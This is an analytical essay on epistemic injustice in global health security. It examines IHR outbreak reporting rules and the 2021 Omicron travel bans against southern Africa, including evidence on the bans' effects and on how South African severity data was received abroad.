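# Epistemic injustice in global health security, and what it implies for reporting AI risks

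## How countries report outbreaks, and what epistemic injustice means

Global health security is the policy field concerned with detecting and containing disease threats that cross borders. It depends on governments telling each other about outbreaks early, and critics have long complained that poorer countries get too little in return for doing so. The usual example is from November 2021, when South Africa reported a new variant of the COVID-19 virus, which WHO named Omicron, and within days faced travel bans from many countries. Some critics call this an epistemic injustice, which is a wrong done to someone as a knower, meaning a person who can hold, give and interpret knowledge. This charge is more specific than saying the bans were costly or useless, and it is not obviously right, because a government that stops flights the day after it hears a report seems to have believed it. Whether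 the charge holds depends on what the reporting rules required of each side and on what philosophers mean by the term.

### From a local clinic to a global alert

Countries report outbreaks under the International Health Regulations (IHR), which bind 196 countries, including all 194 members of the World Health Organization (WHO), according to WHO's *International Health Regulations*. The 1969 version covered only a short list of named diseases. Reza Khabook, a researcher in international law, writes in Völkerrechtsblog's *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026) that the SARS outbreak of 2003 showed such a list was of little use against a new disease. Governments adopted the present Regulations in 2005 and amended them again in 2024. The amended text, printed in full in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), now applies to 182 of the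 196 countries.

Local health workers report unusual events to regional or national authorities, and the national authorities must be able to assess any urgent report within 48 hours. If the event meets the criteria in Annex 2 of the Regulations, the country's National IHR Focal Point, an office that WHO must be able to reach at any hour, has to notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. A country that used both limits in full would therefore notify WHO about three days after the report reached its national authorities.

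Annex 2 is a flow chart for deciding whether a country must notify an event. A country must notify even a single case of smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, human influenza caused by a new subtype, or SARS, without working through the chart's four questions. Officials do work through them for cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, Ebola and several others, and for any other event of potential international concern, including one of unknown cause. They ask whether the public health impact is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk of international spread, and whether there is a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions. If at least two answers are yes, the country must notify the event.

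The guidance attached to these questions is not binding, but parts of it bear on the complaints of poorer countries. Officials may count an event as serious because they need outside help with it, for instance if they have too few laboratories, staff or drugs. The same outbreak can therefore be notifiable in a poor country and not in a rich one. On the question about restrictions, one ground for answering "yes" is that similar events have led to travel or trade restrictions before. Each round of border closures therefore makes the next event of that kind easier to classify as notifiable, and an official who answers "yes" is predicting losses that the notification itself may cause.

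After notifying WHO, the country must keep sending it whatever it has on case definitions, laboratory results, numbers of cases and deaths, and the control measures in use. If it knows too little to complete the flow chart, it should still keep WHO informed and consult it. In return, WHO may not make notified information generally available to other governments until certain conditions hold, such as a formal declaration of emergency, confirmed international spread, or a need for immediate control measures across borders. This confidentiality gives the country some time. Announcing the finding publicly is the most useful thing its scientists could do for everyone else, but it removes most of that benefit.

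WHO may assess reports from sources other than governments, but before acting on one it must consult the government concerned and try to have the report verified. That government then has 24 hours to send at least an initial reply, with whatever information it has. WHO also offers to help assess the event. If the government declines and the danger is large enough, WHO should share what it knows with other countries. Other governments should also tell WHO, within 24 hours as far as practicable, when an imported or exported case gives them evidence of a risk abroad. A country that hopes to keep an outbreak quiet therefore relies on no traveller carrying it abroad and no outsider noticing it.

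WHO's Director-General decides whether an event is a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), the formal alert for an extraordinary event that puts other states at risk through international spread and may need a coordinated response. The Director-General must weigh the affected country's information, the Annex 2 criteria, the scientific evidence, the risks to health and to traffic, and the advice of an Emergency Committee of experts. The Director-General must also consult the country's government, which may present its views to the committee, and the committee should include at least one expert whom that government nominated. The government has no veto, however. If it and the Director-General still disagree after 48 hours, the Director-General seeks the committee's advice and makes the final decision. These steps don't always happen in the same order. In May 2026 the Director-General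 declared the Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda a PHEIC before convening the committee, which no Director-General had done before, according to Khabook's post on Völkerrechtsblog.

After declaring a PHEIC, the Director-General issues temporary recommendations on matters such as the treatment of travellers, cargo and aircraft. They lapse after three months unless he or she extends them, and the Regulations define them as non-binding advice. Even so, Khabook reports that during COVID-19 governments routinely cited PHEIC declarations in their decrees, and courts considered the declarations when judging whether a restriction was lawful and proportionate.

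### What Article 43 asks of a government that closes its border

Article 43 of the Regulations lets a government take additional health measures, beyond what WHO recommends, if it meets certain conditions. Most of the legal argument about travel bans concerns those conditions.

The government must base its decision on scientific principles, the available scientific evidence of a risk to health, and any specific guidance from WHO. The measure must not restrict international traffic more, or be more invasive or intrusive for people, than reasonably available alternatives that would achieve the appropriate level of health protection. If the measure significantly interferes with traffic, the government must inform WHO within 48 hours and explain the health rationale, unless a WHO recommendation already covers the measure. Significant interference generally means refusing people or goods entry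 or departure, or delaying them for more than 24 hours. The government must review the measure within three months. A country affected by the measure may ask for consultations, which stay confidential unless the parties agree otherwise. Article 42 separately requires governments to apply health measures in a transparent and non-discriminatory way.

These conditions are less strict than they look. The 48 hours run from the moment the measure takes effect, so WHO learns of a ban after flights have stopped. The "appropriate level" of protection has no fixed value, so a government that wants almost no imported cases can argue that only a ban will achieve that. Where scientific evidence is insufficient, as it is in the first week of a new variant, a government may rely on the available information, including information from WHO. A ban in that week may be unwise, and it may be discriminatory if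 it covers only some of the countries where the variant is present, but it is not plainly unlawful on the day it starts. The case against it gets stronger if it stays in place as evidence comes in.

If WHO finds a government's reasons unconvincing, Article 43 allows it only to request that the government reconsider. It cannot impose sanctions. Khabook overstates the duty when he writes that states must revise or remove measures that WHO finds unjustified. His account of the 2026 epidemic shows how little the article restrains states in practice. Within days of the PHEIC declaration, the United States barred travellers from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Uganda and South Sudan, and Canada suspended immigration documents for residents of the same three countries for ninety days. Khabook argues that such blanket restrictions risk breaching Article 43 and discouraging honest reporting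 of later outbreaks.

WHO has no sanctions for governments that hide outbreaks or for those that close their borders without good reason. In practice, though, a government that breaks the rules by closing its border gets a letter at worst, while a country that follows them by reporting an outbreak can lose its tourists and export trade within a day or two because of other governments' decisions.

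### Two kinds of epistemic injustice

In *Testimonial Injustice*, the opening chapter of her book *Epistemic Injustice*, the philosopher Miranda Fricker (2007) uses the chapter's title as a term for cases where a hearer, because of prejudice, gives a speaker less credibility than the evidence warrants. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* (2020) gives the example of a woman on a company board whose male colleagues dismiss her proposals because they think women are prone to irrationality. The board may lose a good idea, and the woman suffers a separate harm because her colleagues have refused to treat her as a person who knows things.

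Fricker counts a credibility deficit, meaning less belief than a speaker's evidence and competence deserve, as an injustice only when prejudice causes it. She imagines an ethicist who looks up a new acquaintance online, finds his name under medical sciences, and takes him for a medical doctor. When he criticises a theory in her field, the ethicist gives his opinion little weight. In fact he is also an ethicist, but works in a medical department. Because the ethicist made this mistake without prejudice, Fricker considers it innocent and not an injustice. Even if the search was hopelessly careless, Fricker thinks the ethicist was a poor inquirer but did not wrong him.

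Fricker argues that a hearer's duty is to match belief to the evidence that the speaker is telling the truth. In her view, this doesn't require believing everyone equally, because credibility is not a good to share out like money or health care. A foreign ministry therefore does wrong if it discounts a sound result because the laboratory is in Africa. It can reasonably wait for a second laboratory to confirm a surprising result, provided it would wait in the same way if the first laboratory were in Geneva.

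She also distinguishes prejudices by how much of a person's life they affect. Referees at a science journal may have a dogmatic dislike of some research method and mark down every paper that uses it. Fricker accepts that this is a testimonial injustice and can ruin a career, but she calls it incidental because the victim does not face the prejudice outside research. Systematic injustice, her central case, comes from prejudices that affect a person across work, law, education and politics, as racial prejudice does. Critics of global health usually have this kind in mind, since they connect disbelief in African or Asian expertise with colonial history and unequal wealth. Fricker thinks stereotypes can make a hearer trust a speaker less even when the hearer sincerely rejects them, which makes a charge of prejudice hard to prove or refute.

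The other kind is hermeneutical injustice. Fricker (2008), summarising the book in *Forum on Miranda Fricker’s Epistemic Injustice*, says it arises earlier, when people try to make sense of their own experience and find society's shared concepts inadequate because their group had too little power to help shape them. This can happen even when the hearer isn't prejudiced. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* gives the example of postpartum depression before medicine recognised it. Women who had it could not explain it to husbands or doctors, and often not even to themselves. Doctors lacked the concept too, but only the patients suffered for it. The two kinds of injustice can also compound each other. A woman struggling to describe a condition with no name sounds less credible, and a doctor who already thinks women overwrought will then believe her even less.

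Later philosophers have broadened both definitions in ways that matter when the speakers are institutions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elizabeth Anderson argues that unjust credibility deficits can arise without ill will. People tend to trust their own group, and those who work together tend to develop similar views of the world. These tendencies do little harm until groups live and work apart along lines of wealth or race. The advantaged group then stops listening to the others. Anderson proposes integrating the institutions, because better listening by individuals will not be enough. Trystan Goetze adds that a marginalised group may understand its own situation perfectly well in its own concepts and still suffer because outsiders do not share them. This describes a health ministry or a university department much better than Fricker's original account of people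 who lack the words.

### The version for global health

The most direct application of these ideas to the field is *Epistemic injustice in academic global health*, a Viewpoint article by Bhakuni and Abimbola (2021) in *The Lancet Global Health*. They describe two forms of epistemic wrong. Credibility deficit means, as usual, that people are believed less than they should be. Interpretive marginalisation, which corresponds to Fricker's hermeneutical injustice, means that marginalised people's ways of making sense of the world do not count in the shared discussion. Bhakuni and Abimbola trace both wrongs to the structural exclusion of marginalised people as both producers and recipients of knowledge. They find these wrongs in routine academic practice, in who gets to be an author, how research partnerships work, what editors accept, and which questions and readers a study has in view. One example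 would be a paper about a district hospital that is written for readers in London or Boston and that the hospital's staff cannot use.

Bhakuni and Abimbola's framework requires less proof than Fricker's. Fricker's central case involves a prejudiced hearer, whereas Bhakuni and Abimbola need only show that the structures of research shut people out. That suits a field in which committees, journals and funders make most of the decisions and nobody can inspect a committee's motives. But a finding of injustice in their sense is weaker evidence that any particular official or editor did wrong. Their article makes an argument and illustrates it with examples, but does not measure how often the wrongs occur.

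It concerns universities and journals, while governments report outbreaks. Abimbola connects the two in a short essay for the University of Oslo, where he names WHO, along with journals, research institutions and funding agencies, among the bodies that must act to end epistemic injustice in global health. He argues that people who work at a distance, across divides of income and culture, understand only a small part of the systems they want to change, and that they promote the wrong interventions when local experts have no power over how knowledge is produced and interpreted. This claim is about results as well as fairness, and researchers could in principle test it.

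### Disbelief, unrecognised concepts and penalties

Complaints about how the world treats countries that report outbreaks tend to run together three grievances. They need different evidence and have different remedies.

One complaint is that when a laboratory in a low- or middle-income country reports a finding, foreign officials or reviewers give it less weight than they should. To show that this is testimonial injustice in Fricker's sense, a critic has to establish that they did give the finding less weight, that the evidence did not justify doing so, and that prejudice explains it. The last is the hardest to show, because honest doubt and prejudice can produce the same cautious response in the first days of an outbreak.

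A country's concepts can also go unrecognised. Foreign officials may accept every figure a health ministry sends and still judge the event by definitions of a serious threat that the ministry had little part in writing. The remedy would have to involve the people who write those definitions, since the officials already believe the figures.

A country may also suffer a penalty for reporting, which is a loss that falls on it because it disclosed a hazard, whether or not anyone meant to punish it. Such a penalty need not be an epistemic wrong. A published interview between Fricker and Law includes an example in which disbelief protects someone from harm. An angry customer demands to see the manager, intending violence. The manager steps forward, but the customer is too prejudiced to believe that this person could be in charge, so the manager goes unhurt. The manager has suffered a testimonial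 injustice and benefited from it. The reverse can happen with a travel ban, when foreign governments close the border because they fully believe a country's scientists. If the ban is wrong, it may simply be unfair, because one country bears the losses from a warning that all the others use. Compensation would partly repair that unfairness, but it would not help a scientist whose results foreign colleagues distrust.

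A penalty can also involve an epistemic wrong, though. Governments might accept the scientists' word that a new variant exists but dismiss what the same scientists say about how severe it is or whether a ban will help. It is then reasonable to ask whether the governments had grounds for believing only some of the scientists' claims or were merely prejudiced.

Philosophers dispute whether a state, and not only its scientists, can be wronged as a knower. In *Group Agents and Moral Status*, Lovett and Riedener (2021) count states among the groups that can hold beliefs, and in *Group agential epistemic injustice*, Medina (2022) argues that marginalised groups can suffer epistemic injustice as groups. But in *Collective Testimony and Collective Knowledge*, Faulkner (2018) holds that we can learn from what a group tells us without supposing that the group itself knows anything. Nobody doubts that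 the scientists are knowers, so it is easier to defend the claim that they suffered epistemic injustice than the claim that South Africa did.

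## The Omicron travel bans of 2021: events, costs and effects

### From a failed test to travel measures in 56 countries

Two groups of scientists, one in South Africa and one in Botswana, found Omicron during routine work. In the five weeks to mid-November 2021, South Africa had only 100 to 200 new COVID-19 cases a day. Then cases began to climb around Pretoria, at first in universities and colleges, and laboratories noticed that a common PCR test, which looks for three of the virus's genes, kept missing one of them in positive samples. The Alpha variant had produced the same pattern earlier in the pandemic, but Alpha was rare in South Africa, so the laboratories sequenced these samples first. Viana, Moyo and colleagues (2022), in *Rapid epidemic expansion of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron variant in southern Africa*, date the first eight results to 19 November. All eight belonged to a lineage that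 nobody had described, as did 29 of the next 32 samples, which came from around Gauteng, the province that contains Pretoria and Johannesburg.

In Gaborone, less than 360 kilometres away, a laboratory doing weekly surveillance had sequenced four samples on 17 and 18 November and found an unusual set of mutations. The samples, dated 11 November, came from visitors on a diplomatic mission. The laboratory told Botswana's health ministry on 22 November and the next day uploaded the sequences to GISAID, a database where laboratories share virus genomes. The earliest South African sample that scientists have since identified dates from 8 November.

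South Africa reported the variant to WHO on 24 November, five days after the first sequencing results. WHO's technical advisers met on 26 November, and that day the agency named the variant Omicron and classed it as a variant of concern, the category for variants that spread faster, cause worse disease, or make vaccines, tests or treatments less effective. WHO's *Classification of Omicron (B.1.1.529)* (2021) asked governments to sequence more samples and share the genomes, but gave no advice about borders.

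By then the first bans had begun. Britain's "red list" of countries with the strictest entry rules had been empty since the end of October (Travel Weekly, 2021). On 25 November the British government announced that it would add six countries from midday the next day: South Africa, Botswana, Lesotho, Eswatini, Zimbabwe and Namibia. England would refuse entry to non-residents who had been in any of them in the previous ten days. Passenger flights would stop until 28 November, and from then on returning residents would have to pay for ten days in a quarantine hotel. In the press release, *6 African countries added to red list to protect public health*, ministers also thanked South Africa for its surveillance and transparency. On 26 November Canada barred foreign nationals arriving from southern Africa.

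The next day British scientists confirmed the country's first two cases, in Nottingham and the Chelmsford area, both linked to travel in southern Africa. Ministers added Angola, Malawi, Mozambique and Zambia to the list, and later Nigeria. By 28 November, 56 countries had travel measures meant to delay the variant, according to travel advice WHO (2021) issued on 30 November.

WHO advised against blanket travel bans, saying that they "will not prevent the international spread", burden lives and livelihoods, and discourage countries from reporting and sharing data. But it accepted testing or quarantining travellers, which it said might delay the variant's arrival, provided governments assessed the risk first and set a time limit. By this standard, Britain could defend its hotel quarantine but not its refusal to admit non-residents.

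Britain removed all countries from its travel red list on 15 December. Sajid Javid, the health secretary, told parliament that with Omicron spreading inside Britain and across the world, the list was "now less effective in slowing the incursion of Omicron from abroad" (Cyprus Mail, *UK to remove all countries from COVID travel red list on Wednesday*, 2021). Canada lifted its ban on 18 December. The European Union kept its restrictions on eight southern African countries until mid-January 2022 (Green, *Will whoever identifies the next COVID-19 variant be punished for it?*, 2022).

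### The case for closing the border

On 25 November ministers knew that the variant had many mutations in the spike protein, which most vaccines target, and that it was spreading fast. In Gauteng, where by one survey's estimate more than 70% of people already had antibodies, the share of tests that came back positive rose from under 1% in the first week of November to 16% in the week of 21 November, and to 35% in the week after. A variant that spread like that among people with some immunity might do the same in vaccinated Europe. Nobody could yet know how severe it was, because hospital admissions and deaths follow infections by weeks. The head of the UK Health Security Agency called it the most significant variant the agency had encountered.

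The argument for a ban required only that it delay the variant. Ministers said they wanted to protect the vaccine programme as winter began, and each day without an Omicron wave allowed more booster doses to be given. A government can also reverse a ban within hours if the variant turns out to be mild, but it cannot undo an epidemic. Hotel quarantine for all passengers from the six countries may not have been practical at a day's notice, since the government spoke of only hundreds of rooms on standby.

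Early in an epidemic, infections double at a steady rate, so a ban that removes half of the infected arrivals makes the epidemic reach any given size one doubling time later. More generally, if infections double every T days and the ban removes a fraction f of the infections that would have started the epidemic, the delay is T × log₂(1/(1 − f)). With a doubling time of about three days, as in Gauteng, stopping half of the infected arrivals gains three days and stopping nine in ten gains about ten. Ten more days to give boosters would have been useful, but a government could gain them only by stopping nearly all the infected arrivals, including those who came through third countries.

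### Neighbours without a case

When Britain announced its first list, laboratories had uploaded genomes of the variant from South Africa, Botswana and Hong Kong. The list included Eswatini, Lesotho, Namibia and Zimbabwe, which had no published cases, but not Hong Kong, which did.

There was some sense in this. The Hong Kong case was a traveller from South Africa, so it was stronger evidence about South Africa than about Hong Kong. A country that sequences few samples can have an outbreak without recording it, and the British agency's risk assessments consider how much a country sequences and how closely travel connects it to others. Botswana confirmed another fifteen cases within the week, all in people who had travelled from South Africa or been in contact with someone who had. It was reasonable to guess that the variant had also reached Lesotho, which South Africa surrounds.

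The same reasoning applied outside Africa, but ministers did not use it there. WHO had reports of Omicron from its European region by 29 November, according to its *New COVID-19 variant of concern named Omicron* (2021). By 16 December, the day after Britain emptied its red list, 87 countries had detected the variant. The list never included more than eleven countries, all of them African. Brazil, for example, was never on the list but had Omicron by 16 November, according to *The Omicron Lineages BA.1 and BA.2 (Betacoronavirus SARS-CoV-2) Have Repeatedly Entered Brazil*, though nobody knew that at the time.

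A minister could reply that how common Omicron was in a country mattered more than whether it was there at all. In the week of 21 November, about 90% of the South African tests that could show the missing gene did so, and a passenger from Johannesburg was therefore much more likely to carry Omicron than one from Paris. That is a good reason for treating South Africa differently in late November. It is a weaker reason for restricting Angola, Malawi, Mozambique and Zambia, because the UK government published no figures on any of them when it added them to its list in *First UK cases of Omicron variant identified*. The reason also weakened every day as outbreaks grew in Europe and North America, which made the list harder to defend under the non-discrimination rule in the International Health Regulations on 10 December than on 26 November.

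### What the bans did to the spread of Omicron

Researchers can reconstruct how a virus spread because it mutates over time. They build a family tree from thousands of genomes and estimate where and when each branch arose. When an English branch grows out of a foreign one, they infer that a traveller carried the virus into England at about that time and count this as one introduction.

In *Genomic assessment of invasion dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron BA.1*, Tsui, McCrone and colleagues (2023) traced the arrival in England of BA.1, the branch of Omicron that spread first. They used 115,622 genomes from around the world, including 48,748 from England. They found at least 6,455 introductions into England by the end of January 2022, about 70% of which showed no onward spread in the data. They date the earliest to between 5 and 18 November, before South Africa reported the variant to WHO. Eight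 large lineages account for more than 60% of the English genomes in the study, and six of them arrived before the ban began on 26 November. Three may have arrived before 15 November, when a private South African laboratory noticed the first odd test results. Some of these dates could be too early, because gaps in sequencing abroad can make several introductions look like a single older one.

They also found that introductions up to 15 December, when the ban ended, were only 6% of the total but led to about 80% of the Omicron infections that England reported by the end of January. This supports the general point that early arrivals matter most, which is also the reason for having a ban. It does not show that the ban came too late, because only 29 of the 399 lineages in this group arrived before the ban and the other 370 arrived during it. The ban failed to stop them at least partly because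 they were coming from countries it did not cover. The first introductions came mostly from South Africa, but by late November or early December Omicron was reaching England from a larger group of countries.

Tsui and colleagues say they did not set out to measure how many infections the ban prevented, but their dates limit how much it can have delayed the epidemic. If the lineages already in England on 26 November would by themselves have produced a third of the epidemic, then with infections doubling every three days, closing the border to the entire world that day would have delayed it by less than five days. Closing the border to eleven countries must have delayed it by less than that. Omicron made up more than half of England's cases by 12 December, a little over two weeks after the ban began, according to *Spatio-temporal surveillance and early detection of SARS-CoV-2 variants of concern*.

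The global picture is similar. The best-known estimate, from Tegally, Wilkinson and colleagues (2023) in *Dispersal patterns and influence of air travel during the global expansion*, is that South Africa was the source of fewer than 1% of all introductions of BA.1 to other countries. The study combined airline passenger data with ten random samples of about 20,000 genomes for each major variant. Its estimate was fewer than 2% for BA.1's sister lineage, BA.2, and 37% for Beta, an earlier variant that South African scientists had also identified. But the Omicron estimates run to March 2022, so they include the huge winter outbreaks in the United States and Europe and don't show South Africa's share in the last week of November, when a ban had the best chance of working.

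Tegally and colleagues' more relevant finding is that over 30 other countries were already exporting BA.1 when the bans on southern Africa took effect. They date the bans to December, but the first began on 26 November, when the number may have been smaller. They also compared strict border closures with passenger screening only. Closures were associated with fewer exports of Beta, Gamma and Delta, but they found no statistically significant effect for Omicron. Such data barely cover countries that do little testing and sequencing, and some of those countries may have been important sources.

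Gangavarapu, Abdo and colleagues (2025), in *Cryptic spread of SARS-CoV-2 undermined targeted travel restrictions*, reused these estimates for countries with good sequencing and many passengers from the place of first detection. In the median country, Omicron arrived ten days before the travel restrictions began. Because this result uses the same data, it does not independently confirm the earlier estimates. Their own analysis covered Iraq, which had been closed to tourists since February 2021. Omicron still entered in late November, so even an early restriction was not certain to keep the variant out, at least when other travellers could still enter.

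The most direct estimate of a ban's effect comes from Canada. In *Phylogeographic evaluation of the effectiveness of Canadian travel restrictions*, McLaughlin, Montoya and colleagues (2025) measured how introductions of the virus into Canada rose with cases in the source country in the days before each restriction, and assumed that this relationship would have continued without the restriction. They then simulated the outbreaks that the additional introductions would have started.

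| Variant and target country or region | Length of the measure | Target's share of imported lineages beforehand | Introductions prevented | Diagnosed cases prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha, United Kingdom | 17 days | 50% | 97 | 264,658 |
| Delta, India | 157 days | 95% | 903 | 700,577 |
| Omicron, southern Africa | 22 days | 3% (BA.1) | 10 | 664 |

The 664 cases were less than 0.1% of Canada's Omicron cases in the study. The estimate is so small that, for BA.1, the ban may have prevented no introductions. The United States, which the ban did not cover, was the source of 72% of the BA.1 lineages that took hold in Canada.

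The same results are also the best evidence for the governments, because they suggest that targeted bans can work and that the British flight ban pushed back Canada's Alpha peak by about a month. The larger estimates are probably too high, because the method treats each introduction as starting its own outbreak and takes little account of how one outbreak leaves fewer people for another to infect. But the gap between Delta and Omicron is too wide for this to explain. Speed doesn't explain it either, since Canada stopped flights from India 47 days after its first sample of Delta but acted against Omicron after only 17. The gap arose because nearly all of Canada's Delta was coming from India, while hardly any of its Omicron was coming from southern Africa. No government could have known this on 26 November, when so few countries had reported genomes, but they had much less excuse by the second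 week of December.

### What the bans cost

The losses are harder to calculate than the bans are to date, and none of these four studies of the virus's spread tried to calculate them for the countries on the lists. The bans began as the southern summer was starting, when hotels and safari operators expect their European visitors, and nobody planning a holiday could know when the bans would end. Britain's lasted 19 days. But after South African scientists identified Beta in December 2020, some restrictions on travel from the country had lasted 291 days, by Tegally and colleagues' count. A family or tour company deciding in late November whether to cancel a January trip had that precedent to go on, as did the scientists. Richard Lessells, who helped identify Omicron, told Green that the team had expected travel bans when they passed on their findings.

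Banning passenger flights can also delay goods. The British ban exempted cargo flights, but airlines carry much of the world's air freight in the holds of passenger planes, and laboratories that import their chemicals depend on those flights too. Partly for this reason, WHO asked governments to keep essential supplies moving. On 8 December the airlines' trade body, IATA (2021), repeated WHO's advice and called on governments to lift the bans at once. IATA had an obvious commercial interest in ending the bans, but its position was close to WHO's.

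Canada's figures allow a rough comparison of costs and benefits. McLaughlin and colleagues estimate that the Omicron measures kept out about 1,681 travellers from Africa. They also assume that 1.1% of diagnosed cases are hospitalised, at an average cost that works out to about 23,400 Canadian dollars. On those assumptions, preventing 664 cases avoided seven hospital admissions and saved about 170,000 dollars, or roughly 100 dollars for each traveller kept out. A cancelled trip between Johannesburg and Toronto costs the traveller, the airline and the hotel much more than that. The same assumptions imply that the ban also prevented 0.4 of a death, which brings the costs and benefits much closer if a life is valued at several million dollars.

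That sum leaves out how the gains and losses were distributed. Any gains went to people in Canada, while much of the loss fell on people in southern Africa, including those in countries that had not reported any cases. The Regulations gave them no claim to compensation.

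## Whether the Omicron bans wronged South African scientists as knowers

A travel ban can be costly, unfair and useless without anyone having doubted a scientist's word. To show that the Omicron bans also wronged South African scientists as knowers, in Fricker's sense, a critic has to defend four premises:

1. The scientists were competent to judge what they reported.
2. Their claims therefore deserved a certain degree of belief.
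3. Foreign officials gave those claims less belief than they deserved.
4. Prejudice about who the scientists were explains the difference.

The first premise is easy to accept. *Leading South African COVID scientist accuses West of racism* (Meyer, 2022) describes excellent laboratories that the country built up over decades of fighting HIV and tuberculosis, and a sequencing network that the government set up early in the pandemic. The second is harder to assess, because the scientists made several claims and had better evidence for some than for others. They reported that a new variant existed and was spreading fast. They argued that it was probably in other countries already and that bans would not help. By early December they were also reporting that it seemed to cause milder illness. An official could reasonably believe one of these claims and doubt another, so the third and fourth premises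 need checking separately for each claim.

### The alarm

The bans themselves are poor evidence of disbelief, because governments began closing their borders the day after South Africa reported the variant.

British scientists believed the report too. The British government's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) opened its 29 November meeting by commending its South African colleagues for identifying the variant and raising the alarm quickly. The minutes, *Ninety-seventh SAGE meeting on COVID-19* (2021), list two South African researchers, Tulio de Oliveira and Richard Lessells, among the scientific experts who attended. SAGE had only low confidence that Omicron was outgrowing Delta in Gauteng, but it still advised the government to prepare at once for a potentially very large wave. The third premise therefore fails for this claim.

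### Advice against the bans

South African scientists objected to the bans straight away. In Serino's *Travel bans punish countries for doing necessary work to end the pandemic* (2021), one of the country's leading epidemiologists called the response an overreaction. Shabir Madhi, professor of vaccinology at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, later said on a podcast from The Conversation that four waves of COVID-19 had shown that restricting travel to and from a handful of countries does not stop a variant spreading.

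Ministers may have believed this advice even though they did not take it. SAGE had similarly told them on 29 November that border measures could not keep a variant out completely. It had high confidence that such measures could reduce the number of introductions, but low confidence that this would delay the wave. A minister could accept all of this, along with everything Madhi said, and still think a delay of a few days was worth having. The value of those days depended on the British vaccination programme and on how heavily to count losses abroad, and South African virologists had no special authority on either question.

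The scientists were right that the variant had already spread, and British officials quickly accepted this because their own laboratories found cases within days. Ministers still kept only African countries on the travel red list until 15 December. That is a reasonable ground for complaint, but ministers believed the scientists' claim and were at fault for how they responded to it.

### Reports of milder illness

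The third premise is most plausible for the reports about severity. Fareed Abdullah, a doctor who had worked on the COVID wards of a large hospital complex in Pretoria, reported early figures from it in the South African Medical Research Council's *Tshwane District Omicron Variant Patient Profile* (2021). About two thirds of the 42 patients on the COVID wards on 2 December needed no extra oxygen. Most of them had come in for some other reason and tested positive on admission. In earlier waves, most patients on those wards had needed oxygen. Abdullah warned that he was describing only the first two weeks of the wave, that four in five of the patients admitted were under 50, and that deaths might still rise.

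Better data followed within the month. Abdullah, Myers and colleagues (2021), in *Decreased severity of disease during the first global omicron variant COVID-19 outbreak*, compared 466 patients from the Omicron wave at the same hospital with 3,962 from earlier waves. Wolter, Jassat and colleagues (2022), in *Early assessment of the clinical severity of the SARS-CoV-2 omicron variant*, linked national records of cases, laboratory tests, genomes and hospital admissions. They treated the missing gene on the PCR test as the sign of Omicron and compared those patients with people who had caught other variants, mostly Delta, in the same two months, and with Delta patients from earlier in 2021.

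| Study | Outcome | Omicron | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAMRC | Died, of those admitted | 6% (10 of 166) | 17% over the previous 18 months |
| Abdullah and colleagues | Died, of those admitted | 4.5% | 21.3% in earlier waves |
| Abdullah and colleagues | Intensive care, of those admitted | 1% | 4.3% in earlier waves |
| Wolter and colleagues | Admitted, of those who tested positive | 2.4% | 12.8% with other variants in the same months |
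| Wolter and colleagues | Severe disease, of those admitted | 23.4% | 62.5% with Delta earlier in 2021 |

Wolter and colleagues found that people with Omicron had 80% lower odds of being admitted to hospital, after adjusting for age, sex, province, public or private care and any recorded earlier infection. Among patients in hospital, those with Omicron had 70% lower odds of severe disease than earlier Delta patients. The comparison of hospital patients within the same two months was inconclusive because there were too few of them.

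British advisers took some time to accept this. On 7 December, SAGE noted early signs of less severe disease in South Africa, but it had low confidence in them and attributed them at least partly to patients being younger than in previous waves (*Ninety-eighth SAGE meeting on COVID-19*, 2021). On 16 December, it still thought it was too early to assess severity reliably (*Ninety-ninth SAGE meeting on COVID-19*, 2021). The national study by South Africa's National Institute for Communicable Diseases, *Early assessment of clinical severity* (2021), appeared as a preprint dated 21 December. SAGE's members could read it at their meeting two days later, but they did not discuss it. At a later meeting, they accepted that the virus itself was less severe than Delta and that immunity was reducing the harm further (*SAGE 102 minutes*).

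In January 2022 Madhi and Salim Abdool Karim, a former head of the South African government's COVID advisory committee, complained about this reception in the BBC's *Was South Africa ignored over mild Omicron evidence?*. Madhi said that rich countries readily accepted bad news from South Africa, but when the news was good, "all of a sudden there's a whole lot of scepticism", which he called racism. Karim said that people had expected the worst and, when South African scientists did not find it, questioned whether their work was rigorous enough. But he allowed that the sheer number of mutations might have made scientists abroad more cautious.

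### Grounds for caution

Later research supported Madhi and Karim. *SARS-CoV-2 Omicron variant*, a review of the evidence, reports that in analyses of British patients, the risk of hospitalisation with Omicron was about a third of that with Delta. But this doesn't show that their claim deserved much confidence in early December, when there were good reasons to wait.

One problem was the lag between infection and death. Suppose deaths follow positive tests by two weeks and infections double every three days. Cases then grow about 25-fold before the first patients' outcomes are clear, so dividing today's deaths by today's cases makes even a deadly variant look mild. Abdullah's figures were less exposed to this error because he counted deaths among people already in hospital, but some of those patients had arrived only days before. Wolter and colleagues later avoided most of this error by counting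 only people who tested positive before December and following them for at least three weeks.

Critics also pointed to South Africa's young population, whose average age is 17 years below Britain's. Madhi replied that South Africans were more vulnerable to severe disease because of HIV and obesity, and that the country's excess deaths during the pandemic, at 480 per 100,000 people, were more than double the British figure. The BBC cautions that this toll is unconfirmed. His reply is still a good one, because the population was just as young when Delta was killing people. The age of the patients is a more serious objection. Patients in the Pretoria hospital had a mean age of 39 during the Omicron wave, compared with nearly 50 before, and younger patients die less often whatever the variant. Wolter and colleagues also adjusted for this, but not until late December.

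The researchers could not fully separate the effect of a weaker virus from that of immunity, because most people in Gauteng had already been infected, usually without a test to record it. In *South African Population Immunity and Severe Covid-19 with Omicron Variant*, Madhi, Kwatra and colleagues (2022) found antibodies in 73% of the people they tested in Gauteng, mostly before the Omicron wave. They attributed the low death rate mainly to immune cells left by earlier infection and vaccination, though they had not measured these cells, and added that Omicron might also be less dangerous in itself. If they were right, British doctors could not use the Gauteng results to predict exactly what would happen in a population with a different history of infection.

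British advisers had reason to think their population's immunity differed from South Africa's, but much less reason to think it was weaker, so the difference didn't imply that Britain would do worse. Polity's *The politics of inequity*, an open letter from the heads of several African research institutes, puts full vaccination at 66% in Europe and under 24% in South Africa.

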